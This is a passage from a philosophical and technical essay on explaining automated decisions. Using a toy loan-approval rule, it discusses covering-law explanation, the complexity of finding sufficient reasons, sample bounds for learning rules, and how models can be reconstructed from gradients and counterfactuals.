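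Knowing a rule can fail to settle a case even when the rule is arithmetic. The second lender's formula gives the woman with three small debts a score of exactly zero, which qualifies her, yet one version of the program refuses her. Someone has to decide whether the formula is the rule and the refusal is a fault, or the program is the rule and the formula is only a close description of it.

Filling in the form also requires judgement. Suppose the first lender counts £45,000 a year or more as high income, and a freelance designer earned £38,000 last year and £52,000 the year before. Her income is low by one year's figure and high by the other's. The lender could settle her case by defining income as the average of the last two tax years, which puts her on exactly £45,000. But it would still need judgement for an applicant whose total includes a one-off redundancy payment, or one who spent six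 months on parental leave.

In practice, lenders stop adding definitions once their staff mostly agree about what to enter, which is close to how Wittgenstein thought the regress ends. If software fills in the form from bank records, someone has already decided which payments count as income. A complete rule therefore settles a case only after someone has described it in the system's terms. An applicant who knows the rule can still be unsure of the outcome if she does not know how the lender will classify her earnings.

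### Deriving an outcome and explaining it

Now suppose none of these problems arises, and the refusal follows from the rule and the recorded facts. That is already an explanation on the influential account in Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular conditions at the time.

When someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. Given the laws of heat and the facts about this thermometer, the mercury had to drop and then rise. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, calls the laws in such a deduction "covering laws".

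Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an adequate explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. Hempel and Oppenheim added that an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if we had had it before the event.

The refusal meets these conditions if the lender's policy can stand in for a law. The applicant could also have predicted the refusal before she applied. By this standard, Selbst and Powles were right that a complete rule both determines cases and explains them. Mattioli and colleagues find the same deductive pattern in MYCIN, an early program that applied a set of rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial treatments and could answer their questions about its reasoning.

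Biology and economics are full of generalisations that have exceptions or a narrow scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, some philosophers think these can explain things without being laws. On that view, a lending policy might also explain things, even though it is much narrower than a law of nature and lasts only until the lender changes it.

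Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher extended the idea to neural networks in 2021. In their example, a network's weights and structure take the place of the laws, an image supplies the conditions, and the network's classification follows from these. They argued that a more complicated deduction is still a deduction, so complexity cannot make a system impossible to explain.

Páez disagrees, partly because Hempel required laws to be general and a list of weights is only a collection of particular facts. That seems too quick, because the weights of a single network define a function that covers every image it could be given, just as the lender's table covers every possible applicant. Páez also argues that we cannot verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings would perform equally well. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but the network's owner can read the weights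 from the file.

Chance creates a different problem for this account. In the draw, one in ten applicants with high debt and no guarantor gets a loan. Hempel thought a statistical law explains an individual outcome only if it makes that outcome highly probable, so this rule would explain why the losers lost but not why the winner won. Wesley Salmon, a later philosopher of science, dropped that requirement. He held that when an outcome is truly a matter of chance, we understand an improbable result just as well as a probable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a more radical option, on which statistical theories explain probabilities and not individual results. That option fits the draw best, because nothing in the rule or the facts separates the winner from the losers.

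Even when chance plays no part, a deduction can meet all four conditions and still explain nothing. In an example of Salmon's, all men who regularly take birth control pills do not get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. It follows that he will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

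The lender's rule permits the same kind of deduction. The lender refuses every existing customer who has high debt and no guarantor. The applicant is such a customer, so the lender refuses her. The deduction is valid and both premises are true, but her account with the lender is irrelevant to the refusal, just as the pills are irrelevant in John Jones's case.

We can also deduce a fact from its effects without explaining it. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. We can calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain the height. In the same way, if we know that the lender refused the applicant and that she had a high income and no guarantor, we can deduce that her debt was high, but the refusal does not explain the debt.

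### Which fact to cite

One response to these examples is to look for the facts that made a difference to an event, meaning facts without which it would not have happened. Taylor (2023) applies this approach to automated decisions in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. Taylor claims only that citing such facts is one way to explain an event, at least in part, and adds that a successful explanation must also suit the context.

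For the refused applicant, the test excludes the irrelevant facts that the covering-law model allowed, such as her account with the lender. Two facts that made a difference remain, her high debt and her lack of a guarantor, and nothing in the rule or her file ranks one above the other.

Which fact to cite depends on what the applicant is asking. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses the question of why Adam ate the apple. If the question is why *Adam* ate it, the answer may be that nobody else was there. If the question is why he ate the *apple*, the answer may be that there was also pie but he is watching his diet. Similarly, the applicant may be comparing herself with a neighbour who has the same income and debt but got a loan, in which case the answer is that the neighbour has a guarantor. If she is comparing herself with her sister, who like her has a high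 income and no guarantor, the answer is that her sister has less debt.

Someone who believes that the rule explains everything can reasonably reply that the answer to each question follows from the rule, and that a rule isn't defective because people ask different questions about it. This rule is also short enough that the lender can mention both the debt and the missing guarantor instead of choosing between them. Räz also denies that every explanation needs a contrast, and suggests that the open-ended question of why someone got a result is easier to answer when the model is simple.

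The difference test can also fail to explain a decision when more than one reason is sufficient for it. Suppose an applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor gets a loan. Without the guarantor, she would still have qualified on income and debt, and with higher debt, she would still have qualified through the guarantor. No single fact about her made a difference, although she had two sufficient reasons for approval. Knowing the rule does not settle whether to explain her case by difference-makers or by sufficient reasons.

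Taylor ties the choice of explanation to why people want one. An applicant who hopes to succeed next time needs to know about something she can change. Telling her that the system avoids credit risk and rated her as risky is no use, but telling her that she lacked a loan history may help. Someone who suspects unfair treatment also needs to know how the lender applies its criteria to other people, which an account of one case does not include.

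Sometimes even knowing which fact made a difference to a decision is not enough. In Taylor's example, a mortgage applicant learns that her lack of a long-term loan history made a difference to her refusal. She may reasonably ask why it did. A long loan history might be a sign that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might matter only because it goes along with being well-off. Taylor considers the second basis arguably less fair and points out that it could entrench existing inequality.

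Knowing a lender's complete rule is not enough to know why it refuses the people it does. Two lenders could use the same 16-row table for different reasons. One refuses people with high debt and no guarantor because its records show that such borrowers often default, and the other does so because it wants wealthier customers to whom it can sell investments. They refuse exactly the same people, so from the outside they are the same decision system.

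Defenders of the derivation can reply that asking why the lender has such a policy is different from asking why it refused this woman under that policy. The distinction is fair, and it leaves the derivation intact. But a person who wants to contest a refusal may care more about the reasons for the policy than about how it applied to her.

Taylor doubts that we can get reasons of this sort from an automated system, because a program, unlike a person, has no motives to ask about. The company behind the program may have reasons, but it often doesn't disclose them. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. This doubt seems excessive for a lender whose managers wrote the policy and could be made to defend it. It is more convincing for a model trained on past loans, where the only available reason for a particular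 weight may be that it reduced the model's errors.

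## Having the rule and being able to use it

Suppose a bank gives a rejected applicant its complete model and everything else she needs to derive her refusal. She can run the model and confirm the refusal almost instantly, but she may never find the smallest set of facts that guaranteed it.

If the model uses 40 yes/no facts, predicting her outcome takes one run. She could check whether ten particular facts guarantee a refusal, whatever the other 30 are, by trying every combination of the other 30, which would take 1,073,741,824 runs. To find out whether any set of ten is enough, she might have to repeat this for each of the 847,660,528 possible sets.

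Better methods avoid most of this work for some models, but probably not for all. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardness results below rest on the standard assumption that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

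The two views of what a rule settles differ first over what it means to know the rule. If it means possessing the rule, the applicant knows everything about her case, much as Selbst and Powles claimed, but if it means being able to draw explanations from it, she may know little more than the outcome.

### Reasons for one case and for every case

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, measured how hard it is to find explanations at each level. They call a set of features *S* a local sufficient reason for a case *x* if

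*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every possible case *z*.

The facts in *S* fix the outcome, as with the sufficient reasons described earlier, but here *S* may include unnecessary facts. A global sufficient reason is a single set that passes this test for every case *x*.

The interesting sufficient sets are minimal in one of two senses. A set is irreducible if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features. The lender's applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor has two irreducible reasons for her approval. One is her high income together with her low debt, and the other is her guarantor, which is also the smallest sufficient set.

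The lender's global sufficient reason is income, debt and guarantor, the only facts that ever make a difference to its decisions. It doesn't include their values because it has to work for everybody.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every system has exactly one irreducible global sufficient reason. We can see why by turning any applicant into one with a different outcome, changing one fact at a time. At some step the outcome flips, so the fact changed at that step can decide a case by itself. Every global sufficient reason has to include all such facts and can leave out all the others.

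A single case can have an enormous number of irreducible reasons. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least ten of 20 criteria, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 such reasons, one for each set of ten criteria.

The paper also proves a duality between the two levels using *contrastive reasons*, sets of features that someone could change to flip the outcome of a case. A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every case, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest global sufficient reason. At our lender, changing debt alone or the guarantor alone flips the refused applicant's outcome. Changing income alone flips the outcome for someone with low income, low debt and no guarantor. The global sufficient reason must therefore include all three facts.

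The same holds with the roles swapped. If changing only the features in a set could flip *every* applicant's outcome, that set must share at least one feature with every sufficient reason of every applicant. For the lender, the smallest such sets are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}.

### Why the harder level depends on the model

Bassan and colleagues show that for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off, explaining a single case is easier than explaining all cases together. For decision trees and neural networks, perhaps surprisingly, the smallest reason is harder to find for one case than for all.

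| Model | Check a set, one case | Find the smallest, one case | Check a set, all cases | Find the smallest, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete | Fast | Fast |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

NP contains the problems where a short proof can establish a "yes", and coNP contains those where a short proof can establish a "no". Checking whether a set of facts is sufficient is in coNP, because one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class. Σ₂ᴾ is a level above both NP and coNP, and its hardest problems would probably stay hard even with a machine that instantly solved any problem in either class.

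Suppose a lender uses a linear model that gives 9 points for high income, 5 for low debt, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for being an existing customer, with a pass mark of 13. An applicant with all four has 17 points. To find her smallest sufficient reason, we add up her points from the largest down until they reach the pass mark. High income and low debt are enough, since 9 + 5 = 14.

Being an existing customer changes the decision only if some combination of the other points adds up to exactly 12. None does, so customer status never decides a case. If the pass mark were 12, it would, because high income and a guarantor add up to 11. With 40 other facts there are about a trillion combinations, and finding one with a given total is a classic hard problem, but only when the weights have many digits. On a scorecard with small whole numbers, a program can quickly list every total that applicants can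 reach.

A decision tree is a series of questions with an outcome at the end of each branch. The answers along an applicant's branch are a sufficient reason for her outcome, though often a longer one than necessary. She can shorten it by removing unnecessary facts one at a time, but the order determines which reason she is left with. If the lender's applicant with two reasons for approval drops her guarantor first, she is left with high income and low debt. If she drops her income first, she is left with the guarantor alone. To be sure of finding the smallest reason in a large tree, she might have to try an exponential number of combinations.

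At the global level, the order makes no difference because there is only one irreducible set to find. Checking a set is also easy when the system is a tree, since the check is whether any two branches with opposite outcomes require different values for some fact in the set.

With a neural network, even checking whether one set of facts settles the decision is hard, because it must do so for every combination of the remaining facts. Programs called verifiers can often prove that it does. Finding the global reason takes one verifier call per feature, but finding the smallest reason for a single case can take exponentially many.

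*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), a sequel, reports that a small group of decision trees voting together can still be explained efficiently, but a group of linear models cannot, even when the number of models is small and fixed.

These classifications describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to explain. The global task is easier partly because its answer conveys little. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) concede in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a strict global sufficient reason often includes nearly all the features, which makes it uninformative.

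### Settling for agreement on average

The list can be shorter if the facts on it only have to settle most outcomes. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) define the *local relevance* of a chosen set of facts for one applicant as its precision as an anchor, the share of applicants who match her on those facts and get the same outcome. *Global relevance* is the average of this share over all applicants.

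The lender's figures below are based on all 16 kinds of applicant being equally common. The refused applicant has high income, high debt and no guarantor.

| Facts matched | Local relevance for the refused applicant | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 53.1% |
| Guarantor | 75% | 81.3% |
| Guarantor, income | 50% | 87.5% |
| Guarantor, income, debt | 100% | 100% |

Adding her income to the explanation lowers its local relevance, because high income favours approval and she was refused. This makes searching difficult, since a set of features can fail the required threshold while both a smaller and a larger set pass. According to Bassan and colleagues, Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding even an irreducible reason of this kind is NP-hard for a decision tree.

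Adding a fact divides the applicants into smaller groups, which may make some individuals look less typical but never lowers the average agreement within groups. Bassan and colleagues proved this in a 2026 paper and derived a fast method for finding irreducible averaged explanations. The method works for any model that runs fast, including neural networks, if the averages are computed over a fixed set of recorded cases.

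However, the answer may no longer be unique. For our lender, "guarantor and income" and "guarantor and debt" both qualify at a threshold of 87.5%. Koriche and Bounia also object that recorded cases cover a negligible part of a large input space, so a method based on those cases can miss interactions between features. Their own method averages over all possible inputs and assumes that the features are statistically independent.

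It writes approval as +1 and refusal as −1, and splits the rule into a sum of patterns, one for each combination of facts. Each pattern's share is its squared size, and the shares add up to 1. For our lender, the guarantor alone has a share of 9/16. The overall average, income, debt, each of the three pairs and the combination of all three have 1/16 each. It computes the global relevance of a set by adding the overall average's share to those of all the patterns that involve only facts in the set, then adding 1 and halving the result. For guarantor and income, the shares add up to 12/16, so the global relevance is 87.5%.

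The same list of shares therefore works for every candidate set. Because the shares add up to 1, only a few can be large, so the method can estimate those and ignore the rest. This shortcut doesn't work for local relevance, because the patterns for one applicant count with plus or minus signs, and many small ones can add up to a large effect or cancel each other out.

The method needs no access to the inside of the model. With samples shared between estimates, the number of queries grows roughly as

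*d* × *c*²ᵏ / *ε*⁴,

times a logarithmic factor. Here *d* is the number of features, *c* the largest number of values a feature can take, *k* the number of features allowed in the explanation, and *ε* the permitted shortfall from the best possible relevance. In tests, going from 8 features to 128 multiplied the queries by 18, while allowing one more yes/no feature in the explanation multiplied them by about four.

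Koriche and Bounia compared the method with a greedy one that adds the most helpful feature at each step. They first tried artificial rules in which the outcome depends on whether an odd or even number of hidden features have odd values. With these rules, no hidden feature helps until all the others have been added. The new method found the best explanation in all 130 runs, while the greedy one found it in only 7 of the 120 runs with at least two hidden features.

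On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the gap was much smaller. The new method found the best explanation in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's explanations were never more than 0.018 below the best in relevance. With five features allowed, the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five datasets the paper describes in most detail, while the greedy method took a fraction of a second.

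One dataset describes German loan applicants with 20 yes/no facts. The best three-fact explanation was whether the applicant had a checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether the applicant's savings were under 100 marks. Two applicants who match on all three get the same prediction about 75% of the time.

These real-data tests give little evidence about whether the method is practical. By the paper's formula, finding those three facts took about two billion queries, even though Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of the samples their proof requires. But there are only 1,048,576 possible applicants with 20 yes/no facts, so asking about each one once would have revealed the complete rule. The method should be more useful in larger systems, but with about 60 features it ran for several hours, and no feature stood out enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

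The guarantee was also uninformative for the loan data, because it allowed an error of up to 0.597 (0.35 above the best possible value of 0.247), and this kind of error can never exceed 0.5.

### Imitating the model

Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that approximating a whole model can take a far more complex explanation than approximating it near one case. This seems to contradict the idea that global explanations can be easier to find than local ones. Rao considers smooth models, whose output changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of change in the input. According to the paper, the complexity of a global explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the complexity of a local one grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

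This is partly right, because an approximation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near any particular case, so the local one never has to be more complex. But the proofs do not establish how large the gap is. For the global side, Rao divides the input space into a grid and stores one value per cell, which shows that a long description is enough but not that it is necessary. A separate theorem is supposed to show that every smooth model needs a long description, but a model that gives everyone the same score is a counterexample, since a very short program can reproduce it exactly.

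The local proof works only when the neighbourhood is so small that one value is accurate enough for all of it. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao again divides the space into cells but doesn't count the storage their values need.

A weaker claim does hold. If we divide the input space into *N* cells, and the model's score can either rise or dip in the middle of each cell by more than the permitted error, there are 2ᴺ possible models. No single program can approximate two of them, so most need a program about *N* bits long. With ten inputs and ten cells along each, *N* is ten billion. Near any one case, a single number is enough to approximate the score, so for these models there is a real gap between the length of a general explanation and that of an individual one.

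This does not conflict with the findings on neural networks and decision trees, because the explanations are of different kinds. Rao's explanation is a simpler program that imitates the model, so anyone with a global one could approximately predict every outcome. A global sufficient reason only lists the facts that matter. With four yes/no facts, 218 different rules have the same list as our lender, including one that reverses every decision the lender makes.

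The measures differ too. Rao measures the length of the shortest program that would do the job, without counting the work of finding it, and no general method can find it. Bassan and colleagues measure the work of finding an explanation, which can take years even if the explanation is only a list of ten facts.

### Finding good reasons for most cases

Explaining a model's individual outcomes can be much easier if one accepts a less demanding kind of explanation. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, look for small sets of facts much like anchors. Their algorithm draws the explanations for all cases from one decision tree that approximates the model, without building the whole tree.

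For each applicant, the algorithm first picks the fact that, once known, most reduces the chance that random changes in the other facts will flip the outcome. It looks up the applicant's value for that fact and repeats the process among applicants who share it, until it reaches a set depth. Then it tests the resulting set of facts on random cases. A tree 30 questions deep can have over a billion branches, but explaining one applicant's outcome requires following only one.

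The explanations are therefore consistent with one another, because they are all branches of the same approximate rule. The algorithm can also handle some cases where the usual greedy search for anchors fails. If the outcome depends on whether two facts match, neither fact helps alone, and the greedy search may add every irrelevant fact before it finds the right pair.

Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results because their algorithm has to succeed only for most cases. It also doesn't have to find the smallest reason for each case, since they compare the length of its explanations with the average length of the smallest reason over all cases. Their proof covers yes/no facts when every combination is equally likely, but among real applicants some combinations are more common than others.

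The proven limit on length is also very loose. It involves at least the ninth power of 1/(permitted error × permitted share of failures). For an error of 5% and failures in 10% of cases, that is 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰, far more facts than any lender has. The proof shows that length need not grow with the total number of features, but it does not guarantee an applicant a short answer.

Another option is to build models that are easier to explain. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up the outputs of many small neural networks. If each small network sees only one feature, finding the smallest reason for a case takes a manageable number of verifier calls. If each sees several features, even a small fixed number, finding it can be as hard as for neural networks in general. It becomes manageable again if the features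 interact only within small, separate groups.

Refaeli and colleagues trained such a model on the German loan data. Their method took under four minutes on average to find a smallest sufficient reason, which contained 31% of the features. The standard method of removing features one by one took 51 minutes and kept 66%. These reasons hold only for people whose data are close to the applicant's, so they guarantee less than a full sufficient reason.

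### What possession of the rule provides

The applicant with the 40-fact model can still learn a lot from relatively few runs. In 40 more runs, she can change each fact in turn and see which of them alone would have reversed the decision. If someone tells her that she would have got the loan with less debt, she can check that in a single run. The Court of Justice thought that similar information might be sufficient for CK, the woman refused a phone contract.

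Finding the *nearest* counterfactual can be harder. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that it is fast for decision trees but NP-hard for neural networks. If a bank tells an applicant that ten facts guaranteed her refusal regardless of the others, she cannot confirm this by running the model a few times, although one counterexample would refute it.

A complete rule "tells you everything about specific cases" if "everything" means outcomes, including those of hypothetical applicants. The smallest sufficient reason for refusing an applicant also follows from the rule, but people may not be able to find it in practice. Even a bank that owns the model and discloses all of it may be unable to find the smallest sufficient reason for its own decision.

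## The view that a modest number of explained cases reveals the rule

Customers usually see only a lender's decisions, sometimes with explanations, and have to work out from these how the lender treats people. Optimists think this takes far fewer cases than one might expect from the huge number of possible rules. Much of their evidence comes from security researchers, who worry that when a company explains its decisions, outsiders can reconstruct its model.

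### Learning from bare outcomes

An observer can learn a lot from a few hundred unexplained decisions if she knows what kind of rule to expect. Suppose her rule class *H* contains |*H*| rules, including the lender's, and she sees the outcomes for *m* applicants picked at random. She then adopts any rule in the class that fits all of them. Let ε be the share of applicants she is willing to misjudge, and δ the risk she accepts of doing worse than that. She has seen enough cases if

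*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln (1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lecture notes from Princeton University state the theorem in this form, and notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison trace it to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

The proof is short. A rule that misjudges more than a share ε of applicants has a chance below 1 − ε of fitting one random outcome. Its chance of fitting all *m* is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−ε*m*). The class contains at most |*H*| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all *m* outcomes is at most |*H*| × exp(−ε*m*). The formula gives the number of cases that brings this chance down to δ.

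The table sets both ε and δ at 5%.

| What the observer knows about the rule | Possible rules | Random outcomes that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| A list of conditions, drawn from 10 yes/no facts | 59,049 | 280 |
| A list of conditions, drawn from 20 facts | About 3.5 billion | 500 |
| A list of conditions, drawn from 100 facts | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 2,258 |
| Nothing, except that it uses 10 facts | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,256 |

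In the first three rows, the lender approves anyone who meets every condition on its list. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. For each fact, the rule can require a "yes", require a "no", or ignore the answer, so ten facts allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions.

The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, so doubling the number of rules adds just 14 cases. With 20 facts about each applicant, over a million kinds of applicant are possible, but 500 randomly chosen decisions are enough to predict about 95% of the rest.

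The 14,256 cases in the last row are too many to be useful. Ten yes/no facts allow only 1,024 possible applicants, so the observer would need far fewer cases if she could ask about each applicant once. She could even stop after 973, because the remaining 51 make up just under 5% of the total, but she would only have recorded most of the decisions one by one.

### What sufficient reasons add

Suppose a lender collects ten facts about each applicant but approves all applicants with a steady job, low debt and no missed payments, and only those applicants. The sufficient reason for any approval is then these three facts. An observer who knows that the rule is a conjunction can therefore learn all of it from one explained approval, instead of 280 outcomes without explanations. She learns less from an explained refusal, because failing one condition is enough for a refusal and the sufficient reason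 contains only that condition.

The lender with 16 possible applicants does not use a conjunction, but its rule is still easy to recover. Four sufficient reasons cover everybody.

| Sufficient reason | Outcome | Applicants covered |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Approved | 8 |
| High income, low debt | Approved | 4 |
| No guarantor, low income | Refused | 4 |
| No guarantor, high debt | Refused | 4 |

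(The last column adds up to 20 because four applicants have two reasons each.)

An observer who knows nothing about the rule beforehand can collect these four reasons with four questions, as long as she asks each time about an applicant her earlier reasons do not cover. This system has no other sufficient reasons, so she learns a new one each time. If she were told only the outcomes, she would have to ask about all 16 applicants.

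Background knowledge can replace explanations. If the observer can assume that high income, low debt, a guarantor and an existing account never count against anyone, four outcomes without explanations can also determine the whole rule. For example, if the lender approves someone whose only advantage is a guarantor, it must approve everyone with a guarantor. But the observer would have to pick the right four applicants, whereas with explanations she could start with anyone.

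Some rules take many more explanations to cover. For example, a system might approve an applicant if an odd number of ten facts are true. Computers use similar "parity" rules to detect errors in data, though no lender would use one. Changing any one fact reverses the outcome, so every sufficient reason contains all ten facts and covers only the applicant it came from. Covering everybody therefore takes 1,024 explanations, one for each possible combination of facts.

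A clever observer could manage with fewer. A sufficient reason contains no unnecessary facts, so when it lists all ten, she can infer that changing any one of them would reverse the outcome. Each explanation therefore reveals the outcomes for 11 applicants, the one explained and the ten who differ from that applicant in a single fact, and 128 well-chosen explanations cover everybody. If she knew from the start that this was a parity rule on some unknown selection of facts, one explanation would be enough, because it would list the selection.

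Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, offer a general way to measure how much an explanation is worth. They had in mind the written steps that a language model produces before its answer, but their mathematics allows for any extra information that comes with an outcome. Consider a rule that misjudges more than a share ε of cases. On a random case, there is some chance that it would match the true rule in both the outcome and the explanation. Let *q* be the highest such chance for any of these bad rules. The observer then needs

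*m* = (ln |*H*| + ln (1/δ)) / *I*, where *I* = −ln *q*.

The proof is the same as before, with *q* in place of 1 − ε.

For conjunctions on ten facts, suppose every rule that misjudges more than 5% of applicants would also give a different explanation for at least half of them. Then *I* is at least 0.69, and the number of random cases falls from 280 to 21. If the explanations are unrelated to what distinguishes one rule from another, they do not reduce the number of cases. If every explanation states the entire rule, *I* is infinite and one case is enough. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that with fewer than ln (1/δ) / *I* cases, there is a chance of at least δ that some bad rule still fits everything the observer has seen.

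Complete explanations may spare the observer the most cases when a decision takes many steps. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study systems that apply one unknown rule repeatedly, adding each result to the file before the next step. If the observer sees only the final answers, the number of cases she needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps, though for some rule classes it grows more slowly or not at all. If she sees every step, the number she needs does not depend on how many steps there are, as long as the class of step rules is not too rich. This works only if each explanation contains every step the system took, and a lender's refusal letter normally contains much less.

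### Recovering a network from its gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) introduced a theory of learning a model from its gradients. It was an early proof that explanations can reveal a whole model. The theory starts with linear scores, where one gradient gives all the weights, and extends to some neural networks.

Milli and colleagues' theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of *h* units. Each unit adds up the inputs using its own weights, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score is a weighted sum of what the units pass on. They prove that if queries can return gradients and scores, a number of queries proportional to *h* log *h* is enough to recover the network exactly, with high probability.

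The method depends on the fact that each unit is either on or off. Within a region where no unit switches, the gradient stays the same. It jumps when a unit switches, and the size of the jump gives that unit's weights. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a random straight line through the space of possible inputs.
2. Search along the line, halving the interval each time, for two very close points with different gradients.
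3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The difference is the weights of the unit that switched, possibly with the sign reversed. Repeat until all *h* units have turned up.
4. Get the scores at 2*h* more points, and solve the resulting equations to find the signs.

A lender with two hidden units might use the formula

score = 2 × max(income − debt, 0) − 3 × max(debt, 0),

where income and debt are in tens of thousands of pounds above or below the average. We can keep income at 1 and raise debt from −1 to 2. The gradient starts at +2 for income and −2 for debt. When debt passes 0 it becomes +2 and −5, and when debt passes 1 it becomes 0 and −3. The first jump is therefore (0, −3), which is the second unit. The second jump is (−2, +2), which is the first unit with its signs reversed.

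The theorem's number of queries is close to the minimum. A network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has 100,100 weights, and one gradient contains 1,000 numbers, so no method could recover the weights from many fewer than 100 gradients. A score is one number, so an observer who had only scores would need about 100,000 of them. The theorem requires that no unit's weights be a linear combination of the other units' weights, so it excludes any network with more hidden units than inputs.

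Milli and colleagues also tried a simpler method on larger networks, training a copy to match the original's gradients and outputs. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy with ten gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when it had only the outputs. With random noise instead of real images as input, ten gradient queries got the copy to 84%, while 10,000 queries that returned only outputs got it to 71%. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

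These comparisons favour gradients because they count only queries. A digit image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. A thousand ordinary answers, with a probability for each of the ten digits, contain 10,000. Ten gradient queries may therefore give the copier nearly as much data as a thousand ordinary ones.

### Checking for a single feature

An observer often needs to know only part of the rule. A regulator, for example, may only want to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes, which can act as a proxy for race. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a feature sensitive if changing it alone would change the outcome for at least one case. They work out how many queries an auditor needs to check whether a feature is sensitive, depending on the kind of explanation the auditor receives.

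Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If 1% of such pairs get different outcomes, she needs to test 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

With a linear model, one counterfactual is enough to reveal the rule. The nearest case with a different outcome, measured in a straight line, lies directly across the boundary between approval and refusal, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. The second lender refused an applicant who earned £50,000 and had debts of £40,000. Her nearest counterfactual has an income of £53,077 and debts of £35,385. The changes, +£3,077 and −£4,615, are in the ratio 2 to −3, the same as the weights. If the form also asked for a number that the formula ignored, that number would stay the same, so one query can show whether a linear model uses a feature.

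Anchors may add no information in the worst case. The second lender approves anyone with a score of zero or more, so multiplying someone's income and debts by the same positive number never changes the outcome. An anchor that covers only people with the same ratio of debt to income as the applicant would be true, but an auditor who knew the form of the rule could have worked it out from the refusal alone. With anchors like this, Yadav and colleagues' method needs as many queries as it would without explanations, a number that grows in proportion to the number of features times the logarithm of the precision required.

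Typical anchors are more useful. In an experiment with census data on people's incomes, Yadav and colleagues drew a box around each case and took up to 30 other points with the same outcome from it. This more than halved the number of queries they needed to learn a linear model to a given accuracy.

For decision trees, they explained each case by the path it takes through the tree. If the path does not mention the feature, the auditor changes an answer on that path to explore another branch. The worst-case number of queries is proportional to the size of the tree, but the averages in their tests were much lower.

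| Data and depth of tree | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 levels | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, 15 levels | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, 15 levels | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these trees did contain the feature in question, so the auditor could stop as soon as she saw it. To establish that a tree *never* uses a feature, she would have to explore the whole tree. The method also treats any feature on a path as sensitive. But a tree can test a feature without the result affecting the decision, for example when both branches end in refusal, and the auditor would then raise a false alarm.

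### Recovering whole models from counterfactuals

The second lender's counterfactual shows which features matter, and the ratio of the changes gives the direction of the boundary. The counterfactual is also a point on the boundary, so the direction and the point together determine the outcome for every possible applicant.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual is enough to recover any linear classifier if the system measures distance with a smooth formula, such as straight-line distance. They note that banking rules often restrict nonlinear models, so the result is relevant to real lenders.

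But advice to earn £3,077 more and owe £4,615 less is not very helpful, and lenders may prefer to suggest a single change. They can do this by measuring distance as the total number of pounds changed. In the applicant's nearest counterfactual, her debts are then £6,667 lower and her income is unchanged. This gives the observer a point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. With a distance of this kind, Otto and colleagues prove that *p* + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a model with *p* inputs, which is three for the second lender and 21 for a lender with 20 inputs. If the lender builds in a safety margin, so that small changes in the applicant's circumstances do not invalidate its advice, their method also needs *p* + 1 ordinary outcomes.

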